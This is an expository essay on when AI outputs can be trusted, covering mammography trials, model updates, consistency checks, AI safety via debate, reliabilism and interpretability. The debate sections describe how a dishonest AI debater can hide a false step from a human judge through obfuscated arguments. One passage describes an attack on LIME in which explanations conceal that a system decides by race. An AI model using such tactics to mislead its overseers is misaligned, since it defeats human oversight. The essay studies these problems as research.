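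Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found. The difference here was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, while the rates in the table imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers. If screening with AI support had found the same 338 cancers but left 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Finding more cancers helps if they would have become dangerous, and most of the extra ones were invasive. But some early cancers never cause harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping patients.

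Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings without a significant rise in false alarms, which was the clearest gain. The result applies to radiologists working with the software, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of highlighting suspicious areas.

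Other ways of using such software give different results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women. In Denmark, a different arrangement reduced callbacks by 20.5% and readings by 33.5%. A hospital can't assume it will get MASAI's results if it uses other software or gives the radiologists a different role.

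### Changed conditions and updated models

A model's track record can also become outdated, because its error rate can change even if the model stays the same. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) discusses dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. For example, a hospital may replace the software that formats its patient records. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to see a doctor about a rare condition.

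Retraining the model on newer data is the usual remedy, but the retrained model has no track record. Hatherley points out that additional training data sometimes lowers accuracy, and that even changing the order of the examples can produce a substantially different model. A doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update might get two different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily correct. The doctor might also get different diagnoses at two hospitals that update their copies of the same system separately.

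An update can make a model more accurate and still cause harm. Suppose the old version was wrong on 100 of 1,000 test cases and the new one is wrong on 80, but the old version got 50 of those 80 right. Doctors who have learned where the old version fails will trust the new one on those 50. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a model. The combined accuracy of person and model dropped until people relearned when to rely on it.

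A hospital can reduce this risk by running each new version on stored cases with known outcomes and examining where its answers differ from the old version's. This comparison doesn't show how the new version will perform on kinds of patients missing from the stored cases, so the hospital also has to keep monitoring outcomes. For interval cancers, those outcomes take up to two years to arrive. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, and the program's developer could release several new versions in the time a trial of equal size would take to test the next one.

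Even with an up-to-date record, people can dispute whether a model or doctors are more reliable. A model may be better than doctors across the whole population but worse for patients with a particular disease, and Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. This is a problem for computational reliabilism, the view that we are justified in believing a system's outputs if the system is demonstrably reliable.

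### Verdicts that no later event confirms

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million human moral judgements. A user types in a short description such as "ignoring a phone call", and Delphi returns a verdict such as "It's rude". The developers asked people to check its verdicts, and these people accepted more than 90% of them.

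That figure measures agreement with people, and people have often agreed on moral judgements that later generations rejected. A biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, but no later event will show whether ignoring the call was rude. The feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition is therefore missing, unless other people's approval or disapproval counts. It is also missing for a reward model's score of an essay's quality. A forecast for 2050 can eventually be checked, but too late to help anyone decide now whether to rely on it.

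### Contradictions as proof of error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for outputs that can't all be right. A consistency check has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

We can check a model's outputs against each other when a person can verify that the inputs are related in a way that requires the correct outputs to be related too. For example, if one question is whether a team will win a tournament and another is whether it will reach the final, the second probability can't be lower than the first. If a model answers 30% and 20%, we know before the tournament that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

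The invariance tests in CheckList work in a similar way. Fluri and colleagues extended the idea to tasks where people can't supply correct answers, including rating chess positions. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, they rotated or mirrored the board, which can't affect who should win. The rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of positions, or about 180. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Looking deliberately for positions that the program rated inconsistently found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

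In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After researchers played that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A chess player can tell which estimate was wrong. Contradictions in legal decisions are harder to resolve. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it when researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. At least one decision in each pair must be mistaken, but the suspect can't tell from the contradiction whether he should have been granted bail.

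Passing such checks is much weaker evidence. A reward model gives each text a single number, so it can't rank text A above B, B above C and C above A. It will pass any test for such cycles, however bad its scores are. A model trained on the judgements of prejudiced people could also apply their prejudice with perfect consistency.

Checking moral verdicts against each other can also require a moral judgment, which checking probabilities does not. Everyone can agree that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Delphi should also give the same verdict on two descriptions of the same phone call. But whether failing to save someone is as bad as killing them is a moral question, and a tester who counts different verdicts on the two as a contradiction is assuming that they are equally bad.

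### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined how closely consistency follows accuracy. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster's own probabilities. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

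V = −2 · log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, while answers of 89% and 1% give about 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but an error near 0% or 100% counts for more because it can mean treating a fairly likely event as nearly impossible.

Researchers applied ten kinds of consistency check to language models from 2024 and compared the results with the models' Brier scores, a measure of forecast error, on questions whose answers were already known. In one check, the model gives the probability of P, of Q if P happens, and of both. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. Models that broke this rule more tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check that the probabilities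 of P and not-P add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly better forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of models, and part of the correlation may exist because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can pass the check on opposites without any information about the events, by answering 50% to every question. Those answers fail the check on combined events, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

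Making a model more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large differences between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So once developers train a model to pass a set of checks, its results on those checks are poor evidence of its accuracy.

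### Two systems arguing before a judge

A consistency check can show that two outputs contradict each other without showing which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a debate to help a human judge decide. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to the judge, who picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

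A debate can be much shorter than the full argument for an answer, because it follows only the points in dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her for separate counts below and above 500. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks her to split that range the same way. After about ten splits, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In theory, with perfect play, such debates can settle problems far too large for the judge to work through, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

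Irving and colleagues tried the idea on photographs of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, saw only six pixels of each picture and identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. In the debates, one program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The researchers assigned the roles, so the result shows that honesty had an advantage in the game but doesn't show that training would produce honest systems.

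A debater can construct an argument after choosing a conclusion, since the argument only has to be checkable. For example, if two Go programs evaluate a move differently, they can play the game out from there, and a beginner can count the score.

Some sound judgements may have no such argument. Before interviewers drew out their cues, the neonatal nurses might have lost a debate to someone with a plausible explanation of why the baby was well. Judgements that combine many weak cues are especially hard to defend, because an opponent can win by refuting a single point. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also want the judge to reward a system that admits ignorance and shows that the question can't be settled in the time available.

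On moral questions, the judge may be the weakest part of a debate. Two systems debating one of Delphi's verdicts could bring up facts, such as whether the caller was in danger or the person called was driving, and this could correct a verdict that rested on missing information. But once they agree on the facts, the judge has to decide which consideration matters more, and people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues themselves think it is easy to doubt that debate would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

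### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another difficulty in 2020, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a claim into parts so that both sides know one part is false but neither can find it.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds those factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but he has to choose a range to challenge and can only guess. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and the debate ends without exposing her. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose naturally in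 earlier experiments.

One earlier solution, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), ensures that an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But it requires the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check, so it loses the main advantage of a short debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

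In the simplest version of the example, exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say so, giving each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob no longer has to find the false claim, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates instead.

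The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, since Bob can express doubt about everything she claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can still win if two assumptions hold. First, she must be able to answer correctly every smaller question that her argument raises. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

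ρ · ε,

where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one of them is enough to break it.

The protocol may reject a correct argument if it isn't stable. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability, so the method errs on the side of rejecting. That protection holds on average over many questions rather than in every debate. The method can also require a lot of computation, since the upper bound for Bob includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts at each step. With ten parts, that factor is over a billion.

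An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The result is still theoretical, and the researchers leave it to future experiments to test whether language models trained under these rules would behave as the theorem predicts.

A judgement that rests on many weak cues may meet the stability condition well, because no single cue decides the result. The first assumption is harder to meet. A network that recognises pneumonia in an X-ray may be unable to correctly answer smaller questions about why it made the diagnosis, and without those answers it can't defend the diagnosis. Delphi presents a further problem, because the protocol treats the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as the truth. If people answer those questions wrongly, a debate can lead both systems to the same mistake.

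## Whether reasons should be required before an output is trusted

A system can be right in thousands of checked cases and still give no reasons for its next output. Some philosophers think a good record is enough for a doctor or a bank to act on that output. Others think important decisions should be made with models people can understand, or that the person affected is entitled to reasons however accurate the model is.

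### Treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not insist on explanations from accurate systems. His first premise is that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. His second premise is that tests of a treatment are often more dependable than the theory behind it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

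Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces involved. London thinks medicine rarely has such knowledge, and that patients suffer when doctors value an explanation above a careful test. Since a less accurate model can miss more disease, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". But he would limit each opaque system to the decisions for which researchers have tested it, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

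Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether. They reply that an accurate output helps a patient only if someone uses it well. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy test measures only whether the outputs are correct.

A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. One model is right 95% of the time, but doctors find it opaque and follow it in only half of their cases. Another is right 90% of the time, and doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten. If doctors are no more likely to follow a model when it is right than when it is wrong, they will be right in 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5% of cases with the first model and 0.9 × 90 + 0.1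 × 80 = 89% with the second.

Hatherley and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often reject an algorithm's advice, especially if they are experts themselves, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque. But a readable model may not improve doctors' decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. London also wants trials that compare a system with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, as MASAI did by counting interval cancers. The two sides therefore disagree less about what evidence would settle the matter than about what to prefer in the meantime.

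### Reliable processes and the clairvoyant

London's position is close to reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances (as summarised in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). Someone who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if they know nothing about how vision works.

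The classic objection is a story that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his power. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold it, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. If BonJour is right, a reliable source isn't enough to justify a belief.

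Goldman replied that Norman ignores a reason for doubt. Norman should realise that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now, and a belief isn't justified if the person has good reason to distrust its source. This deals with Norman's case but makes the theory less simple, since justification now also depends on what the person has reason to think.

A hospital that has compared a model's diagnoses with biopsies has evidence that the model is reliable, so it is not in Norman's position. A doctor who uses the model without having seen that evidence is closer to Norman's position. In *Science* in 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues compared this doctor with one who prescribes an approved drug. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that a regulator reviewed it and that other experts scrutinise it. Trust in the regulator and those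 experts can justify using the drug, provided they actually checked it.

### Signs that a system is reliable

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops computational reliabilism, the version for algorithms. He counts an algorithm as reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time, and nobody has to trace how it reached a particular one. People judge its reliability from three families of indicators:

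- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, how developers handle data and mistakes, and whether similar methods have worked before. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test its software thoroughly, and competent programmers now avoid such practices.
- Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm reflects what experts know. For example, a program that defines health by normal measurements may not suit a community that has a different idea of what it means to be healthy.
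- Social scrutiny covers debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities.

Durán illustrates the second family with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal because the network says so. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection with research on either.

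This is a sensible verdict, but it makes computational reliabilism less independent of reasons than it first appears. Durán's objection doesn't require anyone to examine the network's weights, but it does depend on knowing that the network judges people by their faces and on thinking that faces are a bad basis for the judgement. Durán also leaves open how much each indicator should count and what to do when they conflict.

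### Which cases to count

A reliability figure always describes a class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Suppose a hospital uses a model to diagnose a patient who has asthma, and the model's record is as follows:

| Class of patients | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| People with asthma | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| People with asthma at this hospital | 10 | 9 | 90% |

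All three figures are accurate, and the patient belongs to all three classes. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing which class to use, which philosophers call the generality problem. The narrowest class contains the patients most like this one, but ten patients are too few for a precise estimate. The model was correct on nine of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

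Durán concludes from the case of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, that a system may be reliable only locally. After its success in the United States, which some reports say was exaggerated, the program ran into difficulty in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. This disagreement doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

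Ferrario and colleagues want developers to report results for each group that matters. They also argue that evaluations should often test the person and the system working together under a fixed procedure. Both suggestions help, but testers still have to choose the groups. They can't test every combination of age, illness, hospital and machine, so they have to guess which differences might affect the model's errors. Knowing what the model relies on makes that guess much easier, which is one practical reason to want an explanation even if a good record is what justifies trust.

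If people can check the outputs themselves, they don't need to choose a class. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a search for the trails that asteroids leave in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. In that search, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their classifications then flagged 2,487 new candidates in the full archive. Astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the network's opacity did no harm. They would trust opaque methods in astronomy only where other methods provide an independent check, and they see little need for explanations there.

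The figures support them but also show how much the check contributed. The astronomers confirmed only 68% of the new trails, so the network's output alone would have been a poor reason to believe that any one of them was real. Checking the flagged images also can't show how many trails the network missed. And a loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay by looking at her, as an astronomer can check for a trail by looking at a picture.

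### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in Pittsburgh, which Aaron Bornstein recounts in the magazine Nautilus. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Of the several methods they tried, neural networks were right most often. But another method produced rules that people could read, including one to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma.

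Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthma patients were at lower risk described a true pattern in the records. The hospital sent patients with both conditions to intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. A hospital that followed the rule would have taken away the care that kept these patients safe. In their 2015 paper on the case, Rich Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rules had picked up this pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too".

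London thinks the case supports his view. The model correctly predicted who was likely to die under standard care, and the mistake was to use it to predict who would be safe without that care. He would prevent this by allowing only uses that researchers have tested.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the mistake. If the researchers had set aside some of the hospital's records and tested the network on them, it would have done well, because those patients had also received intensive care. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have revealed the mistake, but it would have harmed patients. The researchers could also have changed "asthma" to "no asthma" in some records and run the network again, but only if they had thought of asthma. Because the rules were readable, doctors noticed the problem without looking for it.

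### Three separate questions

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish whether a model's outputs are right, what the model relies on, and whether what it relies on reflects how the world works. This distinction helps explain what went wrong with the pneumonia model. Its outputs were right as long as care stayed the same, but it relied on asthma as a sign of low risk, and asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

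Oh and Jin argue that answering the first two questions, however well, never answers the third. One of their examples is the difference in position between sick and healthy patients in DeGrave and colleagues' chest X-rays. If that difference occurs in every hospital where researchers can test the model, they can't tell from more tests of the same kind whether it detects the position or the disease. They could find out by testing it on an X-ray of a sick patient lying in the position typical of healthy ones, but someone has to know enough to look for such an image or create it.

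Even a model that is right about every possible case may work differently from the world. Two programs can give the same output for every input but calculate it differently. Faithful explanations of the two would describe different mechanisms, and at most one could match how the world works. If researchers build known causes into a model, a faithful explanation of it can also describe the world, but Oh and Jin argue that this knowledge comes from the researchers' assumptions and not from the model's accuracy or the explanation.

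They accept that the first question is enough for someone who only wants a prediction. This suggests a limit on London's argument. Reading a mammogram doesn't change whether the woman has cancer, so the accuracy of past readings is good evidence about the next one. But when acting on an output changes the conditions under which people tested the model, as when sending a patient home changes her chance of dying, past accuracy is much weaker evidence, and someone has to understand the causes involved.

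### Whether readable models cost accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no interpretable model is as accurate. She considers post-hoc explanations unreliable. When a model has several possible explanations, she asked in Nautilus, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" She also argues that an interpretable model is usually available with little or no loss of accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. Rudin adds that people who can read a model notice and correct mistakes in the data, so the next version may be more accurate than a black box.

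Caruana and colleagues' 2015 paper contains an example. They fitted a model of the form

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of features,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are facts about the patient, such as age or having asthma. Each f can be any curve, so the model can learn that risk rises sharply after a certain age. But each curve fits on a chart, and a doctor who disagrees with the one for asthma can change it without affecting the rest. On the pneumonia records, this model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods the researchers compared it with.

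People on both sides cite the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues. London describes them as choosing a less accurate model for the sake of transparency, while Rudin, in a later article with Joanna Radin, counts the paper as evidence that transparency need not reduce accuracy. They disagree partly because they are comparing different models. Neural networks did better than the simple methods in the original project, but the 2015 additive model is much more flexible than those methods.

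The evidence that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy is weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and Radin point to networks that classify images under constraints meant to make them interpretable, without a significant loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues still expect a loss in tasks such as image recognition and the analysis of genetic sequences. Some clients accept lower accuracy. When Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules, the company chose the rules.

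A readable model can also mislead people. As London points out, someone who reads that asthma lowers the risk may take this for a fact about asthma. The doctors in Pittsburgh avoided the mistake because they already knew that asthma doesn't lower the risk, but they might not have noticed a false pattern about a less familiar condition.

### Explanations added to a black box

If no readable model is accurate enough, a hospital could use a black box and attach a post-hoc explanation. Babic and colleagues argue that this adds little. The explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, as LIME's formula does. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, the hospital could use it instead. If it matches in 95 cases out of 100, in the other five it explains an output the black box did not produce. Even when the two models agree, they may have computed the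 output in different ways.

Babic and colleagues say these explanations give users "ersatz understanding". A tiny change to the input can produce a very different explanation, they add, and an explanation may mislead someone investigating an accident about where the fault lies. They think regulators should ask for clinical trials instead of explanations, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, regulators had cleared most medical AI in the United States as substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a trial. They also suggest letting users change the input and see how the output changes.

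Their argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A counterfactual explanation avoids this weakness if a program finds it by running the black box itself. A user who changes the input to see what happens is in effect searching for counterfactuals by hand.

Zerilli gives a more general reply in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He accepts that many explanations of neural networks are incomplete and some are unfaithful, but he thinks they can still show whether a decision was justified. People explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and wishes. For example, they might say that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him, without asking what her neurons were doing. Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form is often enough, provided it also tracks how the system behaves.

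Most of the difficulty lies in that last condition. In Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME, the explanation named a harmless feature while the system decided by race. The explanation had a familiar form, but anyone who used it to predict the system's decisions about real defendants would have been wrong. Zerilli's standard is easier to meet than a demand for a full account of the network, but someone still has to test whether each explanation meets it.

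### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli had earlier argued with Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), that people ask more of machines than of one another. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in this form:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
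2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

Evidence that people misreport their own reasons, such as the choice-blindness experiments, supports the first premise. So does the fact that an engineer can rerun a network with one number changed, which nobody can do with a judge. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

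The second premise is easier to attack. If people and machines are equally opaque, both may need to be more transparent. Courts often require judges to give written reasons, and companies have rules and appeals, partly because nobody can see into a decision-maker's head. Stated reasons can also constrain later decisions, even if they did not cause the original one. A loan officer who says that a debt of £40,000 is too high has to explain herself if she approves the next applicant with the same debt. A language model's explanation to one applicant does not constrain its next decision in this way.

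Scale also matters. A loan officer with a strange rule affects only the people who come to her desk, and they can try another branch. If every branch uses the same model, a strange rule affects every applicant. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, arguing that some kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

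### A moral right to an explanation

The arguments so far treat reasons mainly as a way to get better decisions. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people are also owed reasons because they need them to look after their own interests. Employers, lenders, the state and other institutions have power over people who can't easily leave them. Those people need to know how to act so as to get a good decision, and they need to be able to challenge a bad one, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Both require some idea of the rules and how the institution applied them, so she concludes that people have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law grants one.

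Accuracy doesn't satisfy this right. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants and refuses a woman who is among the other 5%. The model's accuracy doesn't help her show that she is an exception, and if anything it makes her complaint less believable. If she knew that the lender refused her because of her debts, she could pay them off or show that the record of them is wrong.

An applicant needs reasons even if she can appeal to a person. Without them, she wouldn't know which documents to bring, and the person hearing the appeal might simply defer to the model. A stronger objection to requiring reasons is that if only a less accurate model can give them, other applicants will get wrong decisions. The right to reasons may therefore have to give way when the loss of accuracy is large, or a short, truthful account of the main factors may have to be enough. An untruthful account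 would defeat the purpose, because it would lead her to change or dispute the wrong thing.

The strength of the claim also depends on the kind of decision. When a network classifies a patient's heart rhythm, she and her doctor both mostly want the right diagnosis. It is different when people compete for something scarce. Babic and colleagues generally oppose requiring explanations for medical AI, but they make an exception for a system that decides which patients with kidney damage get a limited supply of dialysis machines. They think the hospital should use an interpretable model with rules and reasons fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate.
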